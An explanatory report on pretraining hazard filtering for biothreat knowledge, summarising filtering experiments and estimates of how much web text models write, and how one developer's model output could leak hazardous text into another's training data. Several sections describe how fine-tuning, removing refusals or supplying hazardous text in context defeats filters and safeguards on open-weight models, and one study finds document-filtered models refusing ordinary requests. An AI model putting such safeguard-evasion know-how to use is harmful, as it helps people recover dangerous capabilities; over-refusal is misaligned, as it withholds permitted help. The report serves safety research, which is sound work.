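# How one developer's pretraining hazard filtering depends on what other developers release

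## Where training text comes from and what a hazard filter does

A large language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Much of that corpus comes from the public web, which includes some text that teaches dangerous technical skills, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Some developers remove such text before training begins. This is called pretraining data filtering, or hazard filtering when the target is dangerous knowledge. The reasoning is that a model that was never trained on the material can reveal little of it, even to a user who gets past its refusals.

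A filter works on one developer's copy of the web at one point in time. Suppose that developer A filters its data and developer B does not. B's model can explain, step by step, a laboratory technique that A removed from its data. A user asks B's model for the explanation and posts the answer on a forum. Months later, A's crawler copies the forum page while collecting data for A's next model. A runs its filter again, but if the filter misses the page, the new model trains on a hazardous text that did not exist when A built its last model.

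The case is hypothetical, and nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of hazardous text passing through every step. Each step is ordinary, though, and two of them, gathering the text and screening it, depend on A alone.

### How web text gets into a model

After pretraining, many developers add a phase on more selective data, which they call mid-training or annealing. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training is the last stage, in which the developer trains the model on a much smaller target dataset. Mid-training uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Its data are weighted towards code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions, but still include some general pretraining text. *A Survey on LLM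 Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of the phase as strengthening chosen abilities, such as reasoning and handling long documents, without losing general ones.

Hazardous text can also enter a developer's training data during mid-training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a filtering study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data. They filtered the data for both phases. Half of the annealing data was web text that the models had not yet seen, and nearly a quarter was academic papers, where one would expect technical biology to be dense.

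The web text comes from crawls, which are automated copies of web pages made at a given time. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, releases a new crawl roughly every month, and its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. Its August crawl ran for two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports that 0.7 billion of the addresses, about a third, were ones that no earlier crawl had visited. This figure is only a rough guide to how much new writing comes in, because a page's text can be older or newer than its address. Common Crawl describes each monthly crawl as a sample of the web, so one crawl may miss a forum post that a later one collects.

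Large developers use Common Crawl and also run their own crawlers. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, collects publicly accessible pages, skips password-protected ones, and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's operator tells crawlers which pages not to collect, according to the company's *Model training notice*. ClaudeBot can therefore collect pages from an ordinary public forum unless the forum's operator disallows it in robots.txt.

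Developers go back to the web as they build new models, as shown by the summaries of training content that they publish under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives a crawling period from about 2018 to December 2025, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives one from about March 2013 to May 2026. GPT-5.5 went on the EU market on 23 April 2026, so the public was already using GPT-5.5 and other companies' models during the last weeks of crawling for Astra. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a ClaudeBot period from March 2024 to July 2026, the month of the model's release. None of these documents breaks the text down by month, and the newest pages may be a small part of the whole.

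An obvious reason to collect new text is that a model's knowledge ends where its training data end. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives cutoffs of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and warns that a model may not know of events after its cutoff. Not every release needs newer data, since Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 share Fable 5's cutoff. But a developer that stopped collecting text altogether would be selling a product that became more out of date each month.

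### The filter

A hazard filter removes hazardous documents from a collection of training text. It usually applies a low-compute screen first, then a more careful classifier, and uses a threshold on the classifier's score to decide which documents to remove.

The screens that need the least computation look only at where a page comes from or which words it contains. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes keyword matching and lists of millions of unwanted web domains, and cautions that both can discard a large amount of usable data. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from scientific papers on what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is close to the real hazard but less dangerous, so researchers can study it instead. They had a language model extract technical terms from these papers, counted how often each term occurred there and in papers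 on general biology, and kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in the proxy papers. The resulting 6,178 terms include the names of particular virus groups but also "bioinformatics", so a keyword match alone is weak evidence of danger. Almost 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms, so they went straight into the training data.

In the full version of the pipeline, documents with two or more terms go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell proxy papers from harmless text. The classifier scores each document. If a document is too long to read at once, the program cuts it into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The string search comes first because it takes almost no computation. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*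 blog post, the whole procedure covered more than 400 million documents using less than one per cent of the computation used for training.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic instead ran a single classifier over the entire corpus, without a keyword screen first. They found a much larger model too expensive to run on every document, so they used a small one. They also tried string matching on a list of hazardous names as a second way to flag documents.

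The developer chooses between two kinds of error by setting the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, while Chen and colleagues report their main results at 0.939. These thresholds can't be compared directly because each classifier has its own scale. The useful comparison is how many documents fall on each side of the threshold.

In an invented example of the trade-off, a crawl contains 1,000,000 documents, 1,000 of them hazardous. The keyword screen sends 80,000 documents to the classifier, including 980 of the hazardous ones. The other 20 contain too few listed terms and go straight into the training data.

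| Rule for the 80,000 documents | Hazardous documents removed | Recall | Leakage | Harmless documents removed (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only high scores | 900 | 90% | 100 | 5,000 |
| Remove medium and high scores | 960 | 96% | 40 | 30,000 |
| Remove all, without a classifier | 980 | 98% | 20 | 79,020 |

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches. Leakage is the hazardous documents that stay in the training data. A false positive is a harmless document that the filter removes. In the example, raising recall from 90 to 96 per cent removes 25,000 more harmless documents. Changing the threshold cannot raise recall above 98 per cent, because the 20 hazardous documents that the keyword screen let through never reach the classifier. Because hazardous documents are so rare, most of what the filter removes is harmless, even under the mildest rule.

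Developers who care most about the hazard accept the false positives. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and one of their two filters used no classifier, like the bottom row of the table. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which deals with harmful text more broadly, scores each document with two classifiers and uses the higher score, so a document counts as unsafe if either classifier rates it unsafe. This raises recall but includes the false positives of both. To limit what is lost, the project also rewrites harmful pages into versions that keep the facts and explain the danger.

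There are reasons to limit how much text a filter removes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that data on biological sequences and pathogens help a model assist with vaccine development as well as with misuse, and that removing all such text would make the model much less useful for medicine and science. It adds that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from documents that are each harmless, a problem that no filtering threshold can fix.

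Recall is a proportion, but developer A's model trains on however many hazardous documents the filter misses. If the next crawl held 2,000 hazardous documents and recall stayed at 90 per cent, leakage would double from 100 to 200 although the filter was as good as before. Recall also depends on the text being filtered, not just on the filter. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on scientific papers would do worse on the same content in another form, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles and added these to the training examples. A chatbot's answer on a forum, with a user's comments around it, is another form, and A would have to test whether its filter catches such answers as often as it catches journal articles.

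### What developer B decides

Four decisions that B makes around a release largely determine whether B's model ever writes the forum post and whether A can recognise it.

B can filter its own pretraining data, which affects what the model knows. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has done this. OpenAI disclosed it for the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card, in which OpenAI says it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But EleutherAI observed that no company that reported such filtering had described its method or how much data it removed.

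B can also publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through the developer's service. After release, the developer of a closed model can still monitor what users ask, block some answers, suspend accounts and change the safeguards. No one can recall the copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them, and O'Brien and colleagues regard others' freedom to modify such a model as the defining problem of its safety.

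The third decision is how far to restrict outputs. B can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second program to block hazardous answers, or limit the sensitive abilities to verified customers. These measures leave the hazardous knowledge in the model. Their effectiveness also depends on whether B releases the weights. EleutherAI argues that refusals and input filters have a chance of working only where users must go through an interface that the developer monitors, because people who have the weights can train the refusals away.

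Finally, B can mark outputs as machine-written by attaching a label to the file or building a faint statistical pattern into the choice of words. A crawler operator who can detect the mark could set the page aside or examine it more strictly, though the mark doesn't make a hazardous explanation any less hazardous. Without a mark, a filter of the kind described above scores the page on its content alone, and A has no easy way to learn that a model wrote it.

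B may combine the four in any way. A developer can filter its data and then release the weights publicly, as OpenAI did in 2025, or leave the data unfiltered and rely on blocking hazardous answers at its own service. A's concern is how much hazardous text from B's model ends up on pages that A will later collect.

### The web route and deliberate training on model outputs

Developers also commonly have a strong model write examples to train a new one. This is called distillation when the aim is to pass on the strong model's abilities. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists this synthetic data in a separate section from crawled pages. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that produced the data, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. Anthropic also lists synthetic data from other models as a source for Claude Sonnet 5.5, separately from public internet text.

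When a developer deliberately trains on a model's answers, it picks the model, usually writes the prompts, and can inspect or discard the answers before using them. If hazardous text gets in this way, the developer can trace it to one of its own decisions. When model-written text comes in from the web, the developer hasn't chosen the models or the prompts. The text comes from many models through many users, is mostly unlabeled, and is mixed with human writing on the same pages.

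The line between deliberate training and the web route is not always clear. Anthropic's training data for Claude Opus 5 include specialised public datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, and somebody may have filled such a dataset with a model's answers. This counts as deliberate training if the developer selects the dataset knowing what it contains, but as the web route if a crawler collects the same answers from an ordinary page. A's filtering depends on B's release through the web route, and "returning text" refers only to text that a language model wrote, that someone posted on the web, and that a later crawl collected.

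## What filtering has achieved on text that does not change

The main estimates of what hazard filtering can do come from experiments that each use a single corpus. Researchers train one model on the original corpus and another on what remains after filtering, then test both on the hazardous subject. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the filter. The corpus has to stay the same, because otherwise new text could also have caused the difference. But developer A trains successive models on a web that changes between them, and none of the experiments includes a second crawl, collected after other developers' models had added to the web.

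### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest account. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The baseline model trained on the unfiltered corpus. For the second model, a "strong" filter removed every document that the keyword list flagged, which came to 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents. For the third, a "weak" filter treated the pretraining text in the same way but let the classifier decide about flagged annealing documents, and removed 4.96 per cent of them. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text twice to keep the token counts equal.

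The researchers measured biothreat knowledge by proxy with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so a model can score well above chance while knowing very little. They therefore made two harder versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and presents each answer separately, so that the model cannot compare the options.

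When the answers were presented separately, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the baseline but stayed above chance, so "near chance" accurately describes only the first format. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The baseline was also fairly weak, because the team trained it only until it reached 50 per cent on the original test and spent the rest of the computing budget on filtering experiments.

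The result that drew the most attention concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on the proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored well below the baseline. The team also tested Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up, and it lost its effect much sooner. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid it, while the same text did not change the filtered models' scores.

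The researchers point out that ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They expect good hazardous text to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their argument assumes that such text stays scarce.

In another test, the team fine-tuned models on either the 80,000 removed annealing documents that the classifier had scored highest or an equal quantity of proxy papers. The models learned less from the removed documents than from the papers. The researchers think the difference would probably shrink for someone who had everything the filter removed. This is the closest the study comes to testing what happens when hazardous text returns to the training data. But the models received the text in one concentrated dose after pretraining,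 whereas returning text would be scattered through the next corpus, so the result is weak evidence of how much knowledge a later crawl would restore.

The longer version of the paper also reports a failed experiment with machine-written text. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers with false information and mixed the results into the annealing data, hoping that models that learned the errors would be harder to teach the truth. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit cues in the questions. If so, a model can score higher after training on machine-written text about a hazard without having learned anything correct.

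### Hazardous text supplied in the context

A filter affects what a model learns in training, but the model can also draw on its context, which consists of the user's prompt and anything a search tool adds to it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of the proxy papers. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract containing the answer.

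Both the filtered models and the baseline did well on the open-book version. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model lowered its open-book score, but no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test.

The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The test shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a text it is given, but not that it can use the text to plan or troubleshoot. That is still enough to limit what any pretraining filter can do for A. If A's model has a search tool, it can retrieve a hazardous forum post soon after a user writes it, even before the next crawl, and the filter can't prevent this.

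A closed model's developer can control its search tool. O'Brien and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a company could filter hazardous knowledge out of a model and then let trusted users connect it to a database that contains the knowledge. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any source they like.

### Anthropic's paired models

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect for a wider range of hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and describe the models only as medium-sized. They built the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models in a pair had the same number of examples.

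Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 per cent to 30.8 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. Filtering removed 2.9 of those points, or a third, which is the "33% relative" reduction Anthropic reports. Tests of prose, code, general knowledge and natural science showed no significant drop. Results in mathematics were noisier, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others.

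Anthropic's filtering removed a third of the measured knowledge, much less than O'Brien's, which brought models close to chance, but the two results are hard to compare. Anthropic used ordinary multiple-choice questions, and O'Brien's filtered models also stayed above chance in that format. O'Brien's team was willing to discard about a twelfth of its documents, many of them harmless. Anthropic chose a threshold that preserved useful abilities and does not report what share of the data it removed.

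The study also found that a classifier can score well on a test and still filter poorly. The team had no labelled documents, so it had language models write harmful and harmless ones and tested every classification method except string matching on them. Methods were ranked by F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged documents that are harmful and has a maximum of 1. A large prompted model scored highest at 0.96, ahead of the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. But when the researchers added the large model as a second step in the filter, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A faces the reverse mismatch if it tunes a filter on human-written pages and then applies it to a crawl with more chatbot answers.

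Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge, and list this as future work.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards whole pages, although a long harmless article may contain two hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a fixed public collection of educational web pages.

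Researchers tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering harmed the model's biology ability less than document filtering did.

An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest models trained with token removal while using about one seven-thousandth of their computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. However, models filtered by either method scored around chance on two medical examinations, so a very large difference between methods in this computation measure can correspond to a small difference in exam results.

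Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Filtered models still improved on medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered models did, so the gap widened. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but the trend was measured only up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse if sufficiently capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, likewise treat it as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

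The study offers the best evidence so far on how leakage reduces a filter's effectiveness. The best token classifier disagreed with the researchers' reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random, a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. At high error rates, further errors mattered little because most of the filter's benefit was already lost. The experiment tested only random errors, so it does not show what happens when a filter misses many documents of one kind, as it would if it failed to recognise chatbot answers.

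A developer can make up for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removes much more text. Rathi and Radford found that this can work if the model is large enough to learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but that it also lowers performance in all areas.

Their fine-tuning results are less favourable to document filtering than O'Brien's. They compared filtering with an unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Restoring the medical knowledge of the largest models took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that document filtering had an advantage of more than ten times over post-training safeguards. The two studies used different subjects, safeguards and measures of recovery, so their figures do not contradict each other,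 but the tenfold advantage does not hold for document filtering in general.

Filtering could also make a model harder to control on the filtered subject, since a model may need to know something about a hazard to recognise it. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching the models to refuse medical questions. Models trained with token removal refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other requests. Models trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

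### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI's evidence on gpt-oss points to the opposite conclusion. The company released this open-weight model in August 2025 after filtering its pretraining data for biosecurity hazards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how dangerous the model could become if a skilled attacker fine-tuned it, but they also briefly examined whether the filtering had made a difference.

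OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss with the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear text that it had developed for GPT-4o, and it cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scores about the same on general tests of science and mathematics but whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. They trained both models on the same data to stop them refusing, so that refusals could not hide what either model knew. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two reached similar scores, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that pretraining filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

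Casper and colleagues describe this as an ineffective implementation of filtering. They take the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* as a sign that results may depend on the details of the method, and add that the lack of disclosure makes close comparison difficult. "Ineffective" is a stronger word than the experiment supports. The paper says that o4-mini's data was not halved in the same way, but not whether it was passed through the GPT-4o filters. If it was, both models had the same hazard filter, and the comparison measured only the effect of halving the biology text.

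Halving might do little because the training data would usually still contain each fact, only in fewer documents. If it drops each document with a probability of one half, a fact that appears in 20 documents has about a one in a million chance of disappearing completely, and a fact that appears in only three has a seven in eight chance of surviving. O'Brien's strong filter, by contrast, removed every document with enough suspicious terms, so whole subjects came close to disappearing.

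OpenAI's comparison is also less controlled than the others. O'Brien's and Anthropic's researchers trained models that differed, as far as possible, only in their data. OpenAI compared two separate products, whose many other differences could hide a moderate effect of filtering. OpenAI's models are also much more capable than O'Brien's, and its biology evaluations include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols as well as recalling facts. A strong reasoning model may be able to use general biology to work out answers that a small model would have to remember.

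The halving looks like the most likely explanation, because it would leave most facts in place whatever the model or the test. But the published evidence is not enough to distinguish it from the others. Doing so would require training a model of gpt-oss's size twice, once with the hazardous documents and once without, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Wallace and colleagues note that further pretraining on the documents they had filtered out might increase the model's abilities, so they do not treat those documents as useless to an attacker.

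Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering builds more durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a tendency, such as toxic language, or a very narrow scientific topic. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, whose filter targeted harmful text in general, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency from almost anywhere in the training data. On this view, weapons-relevant biology is among the better subjects for a filter, but because the knowledge depends on so few documents, a few leaked ones could matter a great deal.

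### O'Brien's reassessment

By autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, worried that the paper had made filtering look too strong. He still thought that filtering prevents a model from learning the material, but he was concerned that this is not enough for an open-weight model, because attackers can fine-tune it on relevant text or put the text in its context. The paper reports both weaknesses, but in hindsight he felt it should have emphasized them more. He expected aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models became more capable, and he urged open-weight developers to invest in methods that also stop a model from learning or reasoning about the hazard later.

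O'Brien also withdrew an argument he and his colleagues had made in a footnote to the longer version of the paper. They had played down the open-book result because anyone with a search tool could read the hazardous pages without the model's help. O'Brien now thought that this argument reflected the chatbots of summer 2025. He explained that he could write code himself but still gained a great deal from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who already has the right documents could benefit from a model that works through them.

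The reassessment revises the estimate of how much harm a model can do with text that it did not learn in pretraining. It contains no new measurements and leaves the paper's scores unchanged. The possibility of such harm is a separate weakness from leakage, since it would remain even if A's filter caught every hazardous page in every crawl.

Some readers disagreed with O'Brien about how urgent the problem was. One had seen little about filtering from developers of open-weight models and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. Another argued that the worry was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models anyway. O'Brien cited Moonshot, whose claim to have filtered its new Kimi model had made headlines even though he thought the reported results were weak. The second reader agreed that the model Moonshot was demonstrating mattered, but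 expected the version with downloadable weights to be less capable.

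## How one developer's model output reaches another developer's training data

The filtering experiments used a fixed corpus, but developer A's next crawl will include new pages, some of them written by language models. For one model-written answer to influence A's next model, a user has to post it where a crawler can reach it, and a crawler has to copy the page. The page then has to pass A's general cleaning, which removes badly formed and duplicate text, and its hazard filter. Finally, the model has to learn something from the page. Some text is lost at every stage, and researchers have measured some stages much better than others.

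More model output is probably lost at the first step, publication, than at any later one. Most people who get an answer from a chatbot read it and don't publish it. Nobody appears to have measured what share of answers users publish. Researchers have instead sampled web pages and estimated how many a model wrote.

### How much of the web models write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases, the first from January 2019. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

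The estimate relies on AI detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of machine writing. Detectors flag some human pages and miss some machine-written ones, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share of machine-written pages. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages crawled before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages from that period. They then measured how much it missed by running it on collections of text known to come from models. It caught 72 per cent of the English texts in one large collection and 36 per cent of the non-English texts in another.

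One can calculate the true share of machine-written pages from the flagged share and both error rates. The detector flags machine-written pages at its catch rate and human-written pages at its false-alarm rate, so the true share is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. If a detector with the English error rates above flagged 20 per cent of pages, the true share would be (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23 per cent. The study's statistical model makes the same correction but lets the error rates vary with language, page length and type of site, and adds a second detector for pages containing English.

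Other studies give quite different figures, partly because they count different things.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share written or edited by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English, any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
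| Graphite | New English articles | January to March 2026 | 50% |

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Pew figures, sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls. The lower figure includes many pages older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The higher figure excludes those pages, but it rests on a small and possibly unusual group, because Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10 to 15 per cent of pages. Still, it matches the 35 per cent that Dolezal and colleagues found for newly published websites in a separate study using the Internet Archive.

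Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) covers a narrower kind of page. Graphite, a marketing agency, selected 55,400 pages that had article markup, at least 100 words and a publication date. It averaged the results of three commercial detectors and counted only articles that were mainly machine-written. Graphite says many companies have tried publishing generated articles to attract visitors cheaply, so the machine-written share should be higher among these pages than among web pages in general.

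Graphite's estimate of the share of new articles written by models has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth across the whole web had sped up. Both can be true. If models keep writing half of new articles, their share of all pages will rise as new pages join the old ones. That alone would not speed up the growth, so model-written text has probably also spread to other kinds of page.

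The gap between 33 and 10 per cent for English pages is harder to explain, because both teams took their pages from Common Crawl and used the same main detection model. Part of the gap probably comes from which pages they counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42 per cent of all captures. Pew describes no such minimum. If Pew's sample contained the same share of these short pages and the detector marked them all as human, 33 per cent would become about 19. If the detector also missed 28 per cent of the machine-written pages, it would report just under 14 per cent, ignoring false positives. The rest may come from Pew's detection threshold, which seems to have been stricter, since it flagged only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. This is a rough reconstruction, and neither team has tested it.

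If developer A crawls everything again, the most useful figure is the share of model output among pages of all ages. If it only adds recent pages to an older collection, a third or more of the added pages may come from models.

None of these estimates separates hazardous text from the rest. They count product descriptions, travel guides and human essays that a model polished, so multiplying the amount of dangerous biology on the web by 24 per cent would not give the amount that models wrote. That amount depends on what users ask for and which models will answer. The estimates also treat a forum thread as a single document. One machine-written answer in a long human discussion may leave the page classed as human, even though that answer is the text A is worried about.

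### Where the model-written pages are

Models write far more on commercial sites than on those of universities and governments.

| Domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .net | 20.4% | not given |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Pew's figures for .edu and .gov pages are so low that false alarms could account for much of them. The same detector flagged 0.6 per cent of .edu pages in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Visokay and colleagues corrected for such errors and still found a rise of 4 to 5 points on both kinds of site since the end of 2021. After they adjusted for differences in language, page length and links, the gap between .com and .gov pages narrowed from nearly 24 points to about 19.

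The share of pages that models have written or edited also depends on how well connected a site is. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other domains linking to a site. In the top group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, the share was 11.6 per cent. In the lowest group, made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, it was 27.5 per cent. The two lowest groups produced almost four-fifths of the growth since December 2021.

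Human-written material on dangerous biology is probably concentrated on the sites of universities, public agencies and scientific publishers. If so, model-written text that enters training data would tend to come from other places. A developer that closely monitored scientific sites could still collect a machine-written explanation from a little-known commercial forum.

### What crawlers copy

Visokay and colleagues note that logins, apps and blocks on crawlers keep much of the content on major social media platforms out of Common Crawl, even where anyone can read the posts. A model's answer shared in a private chat group or on a blocked platform therefore stays out of the crawl unless someone copies it to an open page.

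Some of the few direct observations of machine-generated pages reaching a crawl come from research on protests against AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that feed generated pages to crawlers to waste their time or spoil their data. It searched the Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026 for the output of eight public sites and found 704 copies of pages from three of them. Of the other five sites, one blocked AI crawlers, one assembled its text in the visitor's browser so that the stored page was empty, and one returned only "too many requests" messages. Another served only ordinary blog pages, and Common Crawl had no record of the fifth.

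The three-in-eight rate cannot be generalized to ordinary forums, because the sample is tiny and the tools' developers ran all three sites that Common Crawl captured. But a crawl can miss an ordinary page for the same reasons: the site blocks the crawler, the page is built in the browser, or the crawler does not visit it. Outsiders cannot check whether any of this happens with A's own crawler, because commercial operators do not publish lists of what they fetch or store.

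### What survives quality filtering and deduplication

Developers clean a raw web crawl before training on it. They first extract the main text from each page and identify its language. Then they apply rules meant to remove junk, such as lists of symbols or pages without proper sentences, and delete near-copies. Some also use a classifier that scores how useful a page looks. This cleaning, called curation, is separate from hazard filtering, but it determines which pages reach the hazard filter.

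Zhang and colleagues ran machine-generated material through four public curation pipelines, three for text (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline) and one for code (StarCoder2). One set of documents came from a service that generates deliberately faulty technical text and code. Another came from a Markov chain, a much older method than a language model, which picks each word based on the few before it and produces text that soon stops making sense. Neither set is the same as chatbot output. For comparison, the researchers ran real material through the same pipelines.

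| Text that survived | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made technical text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Markov-chain pages, from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

For code, the machine-made documents survived at 93.6 per cent and unfiltered files from GitHub, the code-sharing site, at 95.0 per cent.

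Two of the three text pipelines kept a larger share of the machine-made technical text than of the crawled pages, but these pipelines keep only English text, and only 28 per cent of the crawled pages were in English. Real technical documentation is a fairer comparison. C4 kept about half of both the machine-made text and the real documentation, DCLM-baseline removed nearly all of both, and FineWeb kept more of the machine-made text. The pipelines removed documents for their form, and the researchers found no sign that any of them removed text for being wrong.

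When the researchers applied DCLM-baseline's quality classifier on its own, it kept 42.6 per cent of the machine-made text but only 11.2 per cent of real English pages from the raw crawl. A fluent, well-organised chatbot answer might therefore be more likely to be kept than the untidy human posts around it, although nobody tested forum pages containing such answers.

Deduplication removes copied text but not newly generated text. One of the three captured sites reused a small stock of pages under many addresses, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Another generated different text for each address, and 495 of its 511 captures were distinct. Chatbots also tend to word an answer differently each time. If fifty users post a chatbot's answers to the same question, deduplication will probably keep most of them, whereas it would reduce fifty copies of one human-written page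 to one.

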